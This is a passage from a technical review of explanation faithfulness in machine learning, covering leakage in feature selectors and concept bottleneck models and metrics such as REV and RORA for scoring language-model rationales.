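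Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage would be impossible with yes-or-no masks and replacement values drawn from the correct conditional distribution. Their argument treats the selection as fixed, but a real selector's choice depends on the input. Suppose the label equals a single fair bit, and the selector reveals the bit when it is 1 and replaces it with a random bit when it is 0. The predictor then receives a 0 only when the true bit is 0, so it can determine the label in half the cases where the bit is hidden. Random replacement makes the leakage much weaker but doesn't remove it.

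The mixing also lets information about unselected features reach the predictor. The method counts a feature as selected only if its m is above 0.5, but at m = 0.4 the predictor still receives a value that has a correlation of 0.55 with the original.

### Whether maximum mutual information is the right goal

The discussion so far concerns information in the mask, but Liu and colleagues also object to the criterion when the information is in the values. In beer reviews, comments on taste help to predict the rating for appearance because good brands tend to do well on both. These comments are a spurious feature, meaning that they correlate with the label without causing it. A selector that starts with irrelevant words can improve its score by moving towards comments on either taste or appearance, and it may get stuck on taste.

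Their alternative, maximum remaining discrepancy (MRD), examines what is left after removing the selection. It maximises

KL(P(Y|X) ‖ P(Y|X₋Z))

where X₋Z is the remaining text. Removing the comments on taste changes nothing if the comments on appearance are still there, so spurious words score zero, just like irrelevant ones. With about 10% of the words selected, overlap with the words that people had marked (F1, out of 100) was between 1 and 11 points higher than with the plain criterion on five of six review datasets. On the sixth it was 25 points higher, but the plain criterion's results there varied widely between runs.

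The criterion can be defended on several grounds. If the label depends on the text only through the comments on appearance, the data-processing inequality guarantees that comments on taste can't carry more information about the label. The criterion therefore ranks the causal words at least as high, as Liu and colleagues accept, and the difficulty is getting training to find them. For a fixed set of positions, the average of MRD's objective is also a mutual information, I(Y;Z|X₋Z), so MRD only changes which information is measured: the information about the label that the selection adds to the rest of the text. MRD would ignore a decisive remark that the reviewer makes twice, because deleting either copy leaves the other.

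The purpose of the explanation matters more than either point. Liu and colleagues want to explain how texts relate to labels, and they measure success by agreement with people. But a faithful explanation of a particular model that recognises wolves by the snow behind them has to select the snow.

MRD does not reward encoding, because a mask that gave away the label would help the predictor with the remaining text and so lower the selector's score. However, it can still omit control-flow features. In the three-bit example, removing the bit that the label copies changes the prediction by 0.53 bits on average, while removing c changes it by only 0.27, so a selector limited to one bit would leave c out. The published training objective also never gives the predictor the selection alone, so it drops the restriction that was the original argument for calling these models faithful.

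Liu's follow-up, *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025), identifies a further problem: once a selection contains some informative words, each additional one adds less information. If each word independently points to the correct one of two labels 80% of the time, the first contributes 0.28 bits, the second 0.18 and the third 0.13, so training rewards completing the explanation less and less. The paper proposes a replacement that selects the parts of the input that the network's weights can pass on, since a weight matrix can cancel some directions in its input completely. This method doesn't use the final output, so it may select words that the network can use but doesn't use for the prediction in question.

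### Running the model again on its own selection

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, connect the selection to the prediction in a different way. Their network reads the full input and outputs a prediction and a score for each feature, from two branches on the same hidden layers. Features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, the network then runs a second time with those features held fixed and the others changed, and the loss has three parts:

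L = prediction error + λ × (mismatch between the two predictions) + ξ × (size of the selection)

The aim is to find a small sufficient reason, which is a small set of features that is enough to keep the prediction the same. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest one after training is NP-complete even in the easiest version, so they train the network to propose one. Whether a set is sufficient depends on how the other features change. Those features can take fixed values (baseline), random values (probabilistic), or the most damaging values within a small distance of the originals (robust).

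| Data | Other features | Size of selection | Prediction unchanged | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Robust | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15 |
| MNIST digits | Probabilistic | 0.65% | 99.11% | +0.36 |
| MNIST digits | Baseline | 23.69% | 96.52% | −1.26 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Robust | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet photographs | Robust | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7 |
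| Film reviews | Baseline | 28.96% | 98.05% | −0.89 |
| Film reviews | Probabilistic | 49.7% | 95.67% | −0.87 |
| Sentence pairs | Baseline | 39% | 95.88% | −0.32 |
| Sentence pairs | Probabilistic | 53.69% | 95.35% | −0.61 |

The new method's clearest advantage is speed. On film reviews with the baseline method, a post-hoc search called SIS found smaller selections (22.57%) that were almost as sufficient (97.89%), but it took 15 seconds per review, while the new method took about a thousandth of a second. Other comparisons favour the new method more, but in those the searches ran on ordinary networks that had never been trained on partly masked inputs.

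The robust figures are weak evidence about the selected pixels. That test changes each of the other pixels by at most 0.12, so the digit remains clearly visible if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual. A network that resists such small changes would pass with almost any selection, including an empty one.

The selections in the probabilistic result on MNIST may also give away the answer. A selection of 0.65% is about five pixels, and it is hard to see how their values alone could identify a digit so reliably amid random noise. Their positions probably also convey information about the digit. The prediction branch trained on exactly these selections, so it could have learned a code, as L2X's predictor could. Giving the selections to a separately trained evaluator, as EVAL-X does, would help test this.

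Passing such a test shows only that the selected features are enough to produce the prediction, which benchmarks call sufficiency. The prediction the user sees comes from the first run, on the full input, so it may depend on features outside the selection. If a film review contains two damning sentences, the network could base its prediction on one and present the other as the explanation, and the second run would still return the same prediction.

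## Measuring what concept scores carry beyond their names

A concept bottleneck model predicts from a short list of named scores instead of a selection of words or pixels. One network, g, turns a scan x into scores for properties such as spiculation and calcification. Another network, f, computes the diagnosis from those scores alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). People choose the concepts and label them in the training data, whereas a SENN can learn its own. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such models from ordinary networks by resizing one layer to one unit per concept. A doctor who disagrees with a score can overwrite it, and f then computes a new diagnosis.

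Although f receives only the scores, this design may not guarantee faithfulness, because each score has many decimal places and f can use all of them.

### Three ways to train the two networks

Koh and colleagues compared three training methods:

- Independent: g learns to predict the concept labels, and f learns to predict the diagnosis from the true concept labels. f receives g's scores only when the model is in use.
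- Sequential: g learns in the same way, and f then learns from g's scores.
- Joint: g and f learn together by minimising the multi-task loss L_Y + λL_C, where L_C is the error in the concepts.

They tested them on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts, where the task was to grade arthritis, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts:

| Training | Error in arthritis grade (RMSE) | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird concepts |
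|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| No concept training | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out that in independent training, f learns from perfect labels but then has to work with imperfect scores. On the birds, joint training lowered the species error by about four points but hardly changed the concept error. One possible reason is that the joint scores carried information besides the concepts.

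### How 0.83 can come to mean "malignant"

Suppose that in a group of nodules, 82% have spikes, half are malignant, and spikes are equally common in malignant and benign nodules. If g can tell which nodules are malignant but not which have spikes, its concept error is lowest when it gives every nodule a spiculation score of 0.82. Giving 0.83 to the malignant nodules and 0.81 to the benign ones instead raises the average concept error by only 0.0003 nats.

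The gain in the diagnosis is far larger. If f multiplies the score's distance from 0.82 by 400 to get the log-odds of cancer, the probability of malignancy is 98% at 0.83 and 2% at 0.81, although a radiologist would read both scores as "probably spiky". The diagnosis error falls from 0.69 to 0.02 nats. λ would have to be about 2,000 to prevent joint training from learning this code, whereas Koh and colleagues used 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds.

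The code also makes corrections harmful. If a radiologist correctly confirms that a benign nodule has spikes and raises the spike score from 0.81 to 1, the log-odds of cancer jump from −4 to 72, and the model's diagnosis changes from correct to wrong.

Researchers found this leakage first in jointly trained models and then in sequentially trained ones, according to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022). The sequential case is more surprising because g never learns from the diagnosis. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained g to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using data that contained no 4s or 5s. The true concepts were therefore always zero and gave no information about the digits. Yet f could use the scores to tell odd digits from even ones 69% of the time,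 compared with 50% for guessing, because the scores also reflected how much each image looked like a 4 or a 5.

Missing concepts make leakage more useful to the model. In another of their tests, the label was whether at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true, but the model had scores for only two. The true values of those two concepts carry 0.5 bits of information about the label, because they determine it when they agree and leave both outcomes equally likely when they don't. The best possible AUC from those values is 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two scores must also have carried information about the missing concept.

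A similar case with a single concept shows how to measure the excess. Suppose half of all nodules are malignant, 89% of spiky nodules are malignant and 89% of smooth ones are benign. The true concept then carries 1 − h(0.11) = 0.5 bits about the diagnosis. The model's spiculation score is above 0.5 for every spiky nodule and below 0.5 for every smooth one, so its concept accuracy is perfect. For 80% of each type of nodule, the second decimal place also reveals the diagnosis:

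| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Spiky | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Smooth | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The remaining 20% have scores of 0.82 or 0.18, which show only whether they have spikes. The uncertainty left after reading the score is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 bits, so the score carries 0.9 bits. The extra 0.4 bits are leakage.

### Two leakage measures from 2025

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as what all the scores ĉ reveal about the label y once all the true concepts c are known:

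I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ, c)

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) had earlier proposed a similar quantity.

Parisini and colleagues instead compare each score with its own concept. Their concepts-task leakage (CTL) is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

and their interconcept leakage (ICL) is the extra information that two scores share with each other:

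ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

They average both over all concepts or pairs. In the nodule example, CTL and Makonnen and colleagues' measure are both 0.4, but the two can disagree. For a single concept, the chain rule gives

I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) = I(y; ĉ | c) − I(y; c | ĉ)

CTL therefore subtracts any information about the diagnosis that the true concept has and the score lacks. Suppose the "spiculation" score actually measures size, and that size and spiculation each match the diagnosis for 89% of nodules, with independent errors. CTL is then zero because each carries 0.5 bits about the diagnosis, but the conditional measure is 0.21 bits. Parisini and colleagues would attribute this to poor concept learning, which a check of concept accuracy would reveal because the score would agree with the true concept only 80% of the time.

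Makonnen and colleagues' measure has the opposite weakness. In the bird data, all members of a species have the same concept labels, and no two species share the same combination. The true concepts therefore determine the species, so H(y|c) is zero and the measure is zero for every model. CTL can still detect when a wing-colour score reveals the species.

The estimators differ too. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the concepts and scores together, then calibrate the probabilities and take the difference between the two losses. If either classifier is poor, the estimate can be too high, too low or even negative. They tested the method on artificial data with 30 levels of leakage, using scores they constructed rather than learned. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, tracked the leakage best, while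 random forests often gave negative values. In a small follow-up with trained models, measured leakage fell as λ rose. They did not test whether the measure predicts failed corrections.

Parisini and colleagues use Kraskov and colleagues' nearest-neighbour estimator, with three neighbours. The leakage measures CTL and ICL were close to zero, as they should be, for hard models, which pass only yes-or-no concept values to f. But the scaling in ICL has no fixed meaning for continuous scores, because the continuous entropy of a score between 0 and 1 is never positive, and such a score shares infinite information with itself.

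### Predicting which corrections will fail

Parisini and colleagues tested their measures against how models respond to corrected concept scores. They replaced every score with the true concept value and recorded how far accuracy fell below that of a classifier trained on the true concepts. On artificial images of coloured shapes, two models had 100% accuracy on both the concepts and the label. With all the concepts corrected, one model's label accuracy stayed at 100% and the other's dropped to about 33%. Their training differed only in λ, which was 0.1 for one and 0.01 for the other. CTL and ICL were both higher for the model whose accuracy dropped.

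The table gives the correlation between each measure and the size of this shortfall, across models with different values of λ. The Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) is an older measure, computed by training small networks to predict each true concept from the other concepts' scores.

| Data | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial table, weakly linked concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Artificial table, strongly linked | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
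| Simple shapes, unlinked | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Simple shapes, linked | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Coloured shapes, unlinked | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Coloured shapes, linked | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL was a statistically significant predictor on all eight datasets. Parisini and colleagues write that both of their measures beat OIS throughout, but ICL was slightly worse than OIS on three datasets. CTL was weakest on the skin lesions, the only medical data, where it accounted for about a quarter of the variation (0.49² = 0.24). The correlations may also be largely due to λ, since a low value causes both leakage and failed corrections. The paper doesn't report whether CTL predicts failures better than λ alone.

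A model can leak heavily and still respond well to corrections, as Parisini and colleagues found with concept embedding models. These models represent each concept with a pair of vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and correcting a concept selects the right vector. On two datasets, the vector matching the true concept also carried more information about the label than the other vector. A correction could therefore improve the prediction by passing on extra information about the label, not just whether the concept was present.

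### Adding a real bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the usual training objective allows concept scores to carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. The objective requires each score to carry everything about its concept but doesn't exclude other information, so even a score that encoded the whole image would satisfy it.

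The missing requirement comes from the information bottleneck, an objective from 2000 that looks for an internal representation Z minimising

I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y)

Z should discard as much of the input X as possible while keeping what predicts Y, and β sets the balance. Almudévar and colleagues apply this idea to each concept separately by penalising I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information about the input that unit j carries beyond its concept. They add random noise to each unit and penalise its distance from a fixed target, which is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Scores of 0.83 and 0.81 differ by 0.14 before conversion to probabilities, so with noise of standard deviation 1, f could tell them apart only 53% of the time.

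Their leakage measure is the share of uncertainty about hidden factors, such as floor colour, that the units remove beyond what the true concepts do. The table compares an ordinary concept model with one trained under the strongest penalty:

| Data | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, penalised | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D objects | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
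| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the first two datasets, the concepts contained little information about the label, so nearly all of the ordinary model's accuracy came from leaked information. On CIFAR-10, the penalty barely reduced leakage.

Low values of this measure can be misleading. With a weak penalty on Shapes3D, measured leakage fell to 2.5%, but accuracy stayed at 100%. Models limited to hard concepts reached only 29.7%, so the units must still have been leaking the label itself, which the measure doesn't track. Makonnen and colleagues' measure would have been better here.

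Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, published in February, report that a bottleneck can raise accuracy. They maximise

I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) − βI(X;C)

where Z is an earlier layer and C the concept layer. On the bird data, one of their two versions gave these results (OIS is multiplied by 100, and lower is better):

| Model | Accuracy | With bottleneck | OIS | With bottleneck |
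|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft scores, joint training | 70.8% | 72.7% | 4.69 | 2.01 |
| Hard concepts, independent training | 64.4% | 68.9% | 3.77 | 3.58 |
| Probabilistic concepts | 71.8% | 74.1% | 4.30 | 2.43 |
| Concept embeddings trained for corrections | 75.9% | 77.8% | 8.74 | 6.15 |

On aPY, a more varied set of photographs, the soft joint model's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 85.0%. On the animals, changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 0.3.

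The accuracy gains on the birds and aPY are consistent enough to take seriously, but the evidence that leakage fell is weaker. It rests on OIS and a related score, which Parisini and colleagues found stay well above zero even for hard models. Galliamov and colleagues found that ordinary concept models sometimes compressed the input more than their own models did, so compression can't be the whole explanation. Their penalty on I(X;C) is also less targeted than Almudévar and colleagues' penalty. I(X;C) is the sum of the information a score carries about its true concept and the information it carries beyond that concept. Only the second part is leakage, and Almudévar and colleagues' penalty leaves the first part alone.

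### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, June 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage makes these models impractical. Concept labels are expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need. If the true concepts leave out something in the image that helps predict the label (I(Y;X|C) > 0), a model restricted to those concepts can't be as accurate as one that uses the whole image.

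Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must divide into a part C̄ᵢ, which a correction overwrites, and a remainder Rᵢ:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders supply everything about the label that the concepts lack.
- Localization: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where −i means all the other concepts. What a concept adds to the prediction is in the part that a correction overwrites.

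To encourage this, training includes an extra loss, which is the error in the label when the true values replace all the concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising this loss maximises I(Y;R|C), provided that localization already holds and f is flexible enough. Localization has no comparable proof, but the paper suggests that training favours it because networks tend to learn simple solutions.

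The main experiment kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A hybrid model with 22 concept scores and 500 unlabelled units identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model with the 22 scores alone. The two models' concept scores were about equally accurate (AUC of 93.7% and 93.9%), and the hybrid gained more from corrections. Without the extra loss, large hybrids and several other leaky models gained little or nothing from corrections. With all 112 concepts, every leaky model gained, though some gained much less than the independent one. The general pattern was the same on four more datasets, although one also required heavy dropout on the unlabelled units.

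It isn't clear how much of the 26-point gain came from filling in missing concepts. Parisini and colleagues used a 22-concept version of the bird data from Espinosa Zarlenga's earlier work and found that a classifier given the true concept values was right 83.6% of the time. If both studies used the same 22 concepts, most of the independent model's errors came from wrong concept scores or the mismatch in its training. So the unlabelled units may have compensated for poor predictions of the 22 concepts as well as supplying information about the other 90.

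Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the models' weights. For each species, the hybrid's five largest weights shared 4.31 inputs on average with the independent model's five largest. Two independent models shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without the extra loss shared only 2.01. The similarity is striking because the hybrid had 522 inputs. But the comparison ignores the combined effect of the smaller weights. If all the inputs vary independently and by the same amount, 500 units with weights of 0.1 contribute as much variation to a species' score as five units with weights of 1.

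Espinosa Zarlenga concludes from these results that most claims that leakage harms interpretability are unfalsifiable, because the people who make them don't define interpretability, and leaky models can do well on the usual proxies for it. This is a fair criticism of the general claim, but two narrower claims can be tested: that each score represents the concept it is named after, and that the scores completely explain the prediction.

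### What a score means and how much it explains

CTL tests whether a score represents only the concept it is named after, and nothing in the defence rules out that test. Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't report CTL or ICL for the hybrid's 22 scores. The scores' high AUC can't replace those measures, since models with nearly identical concept accuracy can differ greatly in leakage. The scores may well be free of leakage, because the 500 other units can carry the extra information instead. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that adding an unlabelled unit to a joint model didn't stop the named scores from leaking, so a builder has to check.

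CTL can't show whether the scores explain the whole prediction. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.0017 for an energy-based concept model, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary one. The energy-based model predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its lower CTL doesn't mean that it explains itself better. The hybrid could get a similarly low CTL even if most of its prediction came from units that nobody can interpret. A builder can test completeness with Elton's second check, which is to try to predict the hybrid's output from the named scores alone.

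The two properties can come apart in either direction:

| Model | Does each score mean what it says? | Do the named scores determine the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts, independent training | Mostly | Yes |
| Soft scores, joint training | Often not | Yes, but partly through their decimals |
| Hybrid with unlabelled units | Possibly | No |

Hard concepts can still leak information through their errors. If g mistakenly marks smooth nodules as spiky mainly when they are malignant, its yes-or-no score carries more information about cancer than the actual presence of spikes would.

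The hard model's concept values fully determine its prediction, however many concepts are missing. The model is less accurate when concepts are missing because the remaining values can't account for the correct diagnosis. Espinosa Zarlenga confuses the prediction with the correct diagnosis in arguing that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing. A builder who chooses the hybrid gives up a complete explanation in return for accuracy, which may be a good exchange if users know about it.

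The evidence on corrections is also more compatible with both sides than their dispute suggests. Corrections fail when a person overwrites the score that contains the leaked information. In Espinosa Zarlenga's test with only 9 of 85 animal concepts, jointly trained soft models with the extra loss were initially more accurate than independent ones, but lost accuracy as corrections erased the leaked information in their scores. Hybrid models kept that information in units that corrections didn't change.

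Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade, although the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. A soft joint model could encode signs of spread in the decimals of the tumour grade, and a doctor who corrected the grade would erase them. A hybrid could keep those signs in its unlabelled units, where correcting the grade would not erase them. But the doctor could tell that something besides the biopsy concepts had affected the recommendation only if the display showed those units' contribution.

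## Testing written explanations from language models

A concept bottleneck model can explain a prediction only with the concepts its builders chose, while a language model can give any reason in writing. This makes written explanations useful for questions whose answers depend on facts outside the input. But a written explanation has no numerical weights from which to calculate the answer, and the model doesn't have to base its answer on the explanation.

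### The order of answer and reason

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend on all the earlier ones. The order of the model's answer and its reason therefore limits which can influence the other.

In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained a model to give its answer before its explanation. They used T5, a Google model that treats every task as turning one text into another. When the word "explain" came before a film review, the target output was "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Without that word, the target was just "negative", so they could also train on examples that had no explanations. People then judged whether each explanation supported the model's label, which measures plausibility. Because the model writes its answer first, the explanation can't have contributed to the answer. Narang and colleagues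 acknowledged that the model might simply make up an explanation that sounds reasonable.

In the strictest reason-first design, one model turns the question into a reason, and a second model turns the reason into an answer without receiving the question. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, built both designs from T5. They tested them on e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and on two versions of CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions. The table gives accuracy:

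| | Answer first, one model | Reason first, two models | Second model with human reasons | Human reasons plus the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.8% | 89.1% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CoS-E 1.0 | 64.8% | 53.5% | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| CoS-E 1.11 | 55.6% | 45.5% | 68.6% | 80.8% |

On the commonsense questions, even human reasons were not enough to determine the answer without the question. For example, one question was what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the human reason was that this usually indicates a good time. That reason depends on the question for context. In chain-of-thought prompting, a large model writes out its reasoning before its answer and has access to the question throughout. The reasoning can influence the answer, but the model can also bypass it.

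A third design produces the label and the reason as completely separate outputs. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) had the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM write answers and reasons, then used the reasons to train much smaller T5 models. The small model outputs the label when given one prefix and the reason when given another. It uses the same weights for both tasks, and the loss is the usual weighted sum of the two errors. A 220-million-parameter T5 trained this way on an eighth of the e-SNLI training data did better than the same model trained on all the labels without reasons.

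Of the three designs, this one links the answer and the reason least closely. The model produces them in separate runs, and neither run receives the other's output, so the two can contradict each other. The aim was to produce an accurate small model, and users can skip the reason.

### Mutual information between the two tasks

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, tried to tie these two runs together. They write V for the model's features when it predicts the label and Z for its features when it writes the reason, and set out to maximise I(Z;V). Their derivation starts from

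I(Z;V) = E[log p(v|z)/q(v)] − KL(p(v) ‖ q(v))

where q is an approximation to the true distribution p(v). The divergence KL can't be negative, so the first term on the right is an upper bound on the mutual information. Raising an upper bound doesn't necessarily raise the quantity below it. They then assume that V is uniformly distributed, which leaves only log p(v|z) to maximise, and put a cross-entropy between the two tasks' outputs in its place.

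This cross-entropy compares each vocabulary word's highest probability at any position in the answer with its highest probability at any position in the reason. This rewards the two outputs for using the same words, which is different from sharing information. If both outputs were always the single word "the", with certainty, the cross-entropy would be zero, but so would the mutual information. The answer "yes" and the reason "horses can carry people" have no words in common, although the reason may determine the answer. The ordinary losses for the label and the reason prevent the model from always producing "the", but the added term is still not an estimate of mutual information.

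The table compares T5 models with 220 million parameters, trained with and without the added term. ANLI is a harder set of sentence pairs, and SVAMP consists of arithmetic word problems. Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

| | Accuracy, without | With | Calibration error, without | With | GPT-4's rating of reasons (1–5), without | With |
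|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 89.5% | 89.5% | 8.5 | 4.4 | 3.24 | 3.03 |
| ANLI | 49.6% | 51.2% | 11.1 | 6.9 | 3.48 | 3.42 |
| Commonsense questions | 63.3% | 63.9% | 11.8 | 13.7 | 3.60 | 3.70 |
| SVAMP | 65.5% | 68.0% | 11.8 | 18.9 | 2.50 | 2.30 |

Accuracy improved a little on three datasets. The largest gain was on SVAMP, where nearly all the reported accuracies are multiples of half a percentage point. This suggests a test set of 200 problems, so the gain would be five problems. Calibration improved on two datasets and worsened on two. GPT-4 rated only 50 reasons per dataset, and the differences are far smaller than the spread of the ratings.

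Another of their experiments casts doubt on whether tying the tasks together caused the improvement. They replaced the cross-entropy with the KL divergence, which rewards matching without rewarding confident outputs. Accuracy was lower than with no added term on three of the four datasets, and it fell to 42.0% on ANLI.

Chen, Huang and colleagues report no test of faithfulness. Their closest result is the correlation between a reason's rating and whether the answer was correct. With the added term, this correlation rose from 0.12 to 0.42 on SVAMP, fell from 0.66 to 0.53 on the commonsense questions, and barely changed on the other two datasets. Even a strong correlation would be weak evidence of faithfulness, because an easy question tends to produce both a good reason and a correct answer, whether or not the model uses the reason to reach the answer.

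### Tests of association

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested the answer-first model more directly with a robustness test. They added random noise to the numbers that represent the input words and checked whether the answer and the reason broke down at the same noise level. On CoS-E 1.0, both held up at noise variances up to 15 and had collapsed by 20. For the hamburger question, the model still answered "have fun" and gave a sensible reason at 15, but at 20 it produced neither. The other two datasets gave similar results.

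The other test checks whether the model's answer and its reason depend on the same input words. The researchers use gradients to find the tokens that matter most to the answer, hide the top 10%, 20% or 30%, retrain the model, and measure how much worse its reasons become. They also do the reverse, hiding the tokens that matter most to the reason and measuring how much worse the answers become. On all three datasets, hiding the tokens important to one output harmed the other output more than hiding random tokens did.

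Failing these tests would count against a model, because if a reason describes how the model reached its answer, whatever disrupts the answer should usually affect the reason too. Passing is much weaker evidence in the model's favor, and Wiegreffe and colleagues describe association between answers and reasons as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Enough noise makes any input unreadable, so two unrelated networks could fail at about the same noise level. A model that answers first also has its answer available when it writes the reason. If noise changes the answer from "have fun" to "indigestion", a reason invented to fit the answer will change as well.

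A model's label and its written explanation can also depend on the same word in different ways. Suppose a model labels a pair of sentences a contradiction because the word "sleeping" often appeared in contradictory pairs during training, but its written explanation is that nobody can sleep and run at once. Hiding "sleeping" would damage both outputs, even though the explanation misdescribes how the model produced the label.

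The score for the quality of the reasons is the accuracy of a separate evaluator given the question and the reason, minus the accuracy of one given only the question. Both accuracies are measured against the correct label, not the model's answer, so an accurate explanation of a wrong answer lowers the score. Even without noise, the answer-first model's reasons scored between −0.9 and −6.2 points, while human reasons scored between 7.8 and 21.3. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may come from poor reasons or from wrong answers.

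### Scoring a reason in bits

Accuracy also misses smaller improvements. Suppose an evaluator gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 from the question alone and 0.9 once it has the reason. It picks the correct label both times, so the reason earns nothing for accuracy. Measured in bits, the label's uncertainty falls from −log₂ 0.6 = 0.737 to −log₂ 0.9 = 0.152, a gain of 0.585 bits. The average gain over many examples is the conditional version of V-information, the information that a chosen family of predictors can use:

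I_V(R→Y|X) = H_V(Y|X) − H_V(Y|X,R)

where X is the question, R the reason and Y the label.

Used naively, this score favours reasons that only restate the answer. If the reason is "The answer is yes", the evaluator may give the correct label a probability of 0.99, a gain of 0.722 bits. The restatement then scores higher than a real argument that raised the probability only to 0.9.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, correct for this by changing the starting point. They combine the question and the label into a sentence that explains nothing, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One evaluator, g′, receives only this baseline sentence b, and another, g, receives the reason r as well:

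REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

A reason that repeats the baseline sentence should score about zero. If the answer's probability is 0.6 given the baseline sentence and 0.9 when a real reason is added, the reason scores 0.585 bits. On one set of commonsense questions, REV ranked four sources of reasons in the same order as human judges, while two accuracy-based scores reversed one pair.

The baseline sentence contains the answer, which limits how much an explanation can add. If an evaluator gives the label a probability of 0.99 from that sentence alone, no explanation can add more than 0.015 bits. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *RORA*, and it may explain why human-written explanations in e-SNLI scored only 0.075. Chen, Brahman and colleagues instead attribute the low score to formulaic explanations of the form "A implies B". Jiang and colleagues also found that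 repeating the question could score 0.436, because REV's evaluators don't receive the question separately.

RORA keeps the question as the starting point and trains the evaluator to ignore wording that gives away the label. It does this in three steps:

1. A small model learns to predict the label from the reason alone. A gradient method identifies the words it relies on, on the assumption that so simple a model can use only shortcuts.
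2. T5 rewrites those words to suit each possible label, while the true label stays the same. The giveaway wording then no longer reliably indicates the label.
3. The evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty if it could predict better on some of them by relying on different features.

The score is then log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x), with the first probability from this evaluator and the second from one that receives only the question. Jiang and colleagues tested it on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts. "Naive" is their version without the three steps:

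| Reason given | Naive | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.673 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer restated | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Stating the answer raises the naive score more than fivefold but hardly changes RORA. Across individual reasons, the correlation with human ratings was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV. But the correction depends on its settings, and a very heavy penalty in the third step pushes every score towards zero because the evaluator also stops using real arguments.

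### Which label is the target

These scores differ in whose answer they use. The table includes leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), an earlier accuracy-based score that averages separately over reasons that give away the label and reasons that don't.

| Score | What the evaluator learns to predict | Label used for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| LAS | The model's own answer | The model's own answer |
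| Wiegreffe and colleagues' quality score | The correct label | The correct label |
| REV | The correct label | The label paired with the reason, right or wrong |
| RORA | The correct label | The correct label |

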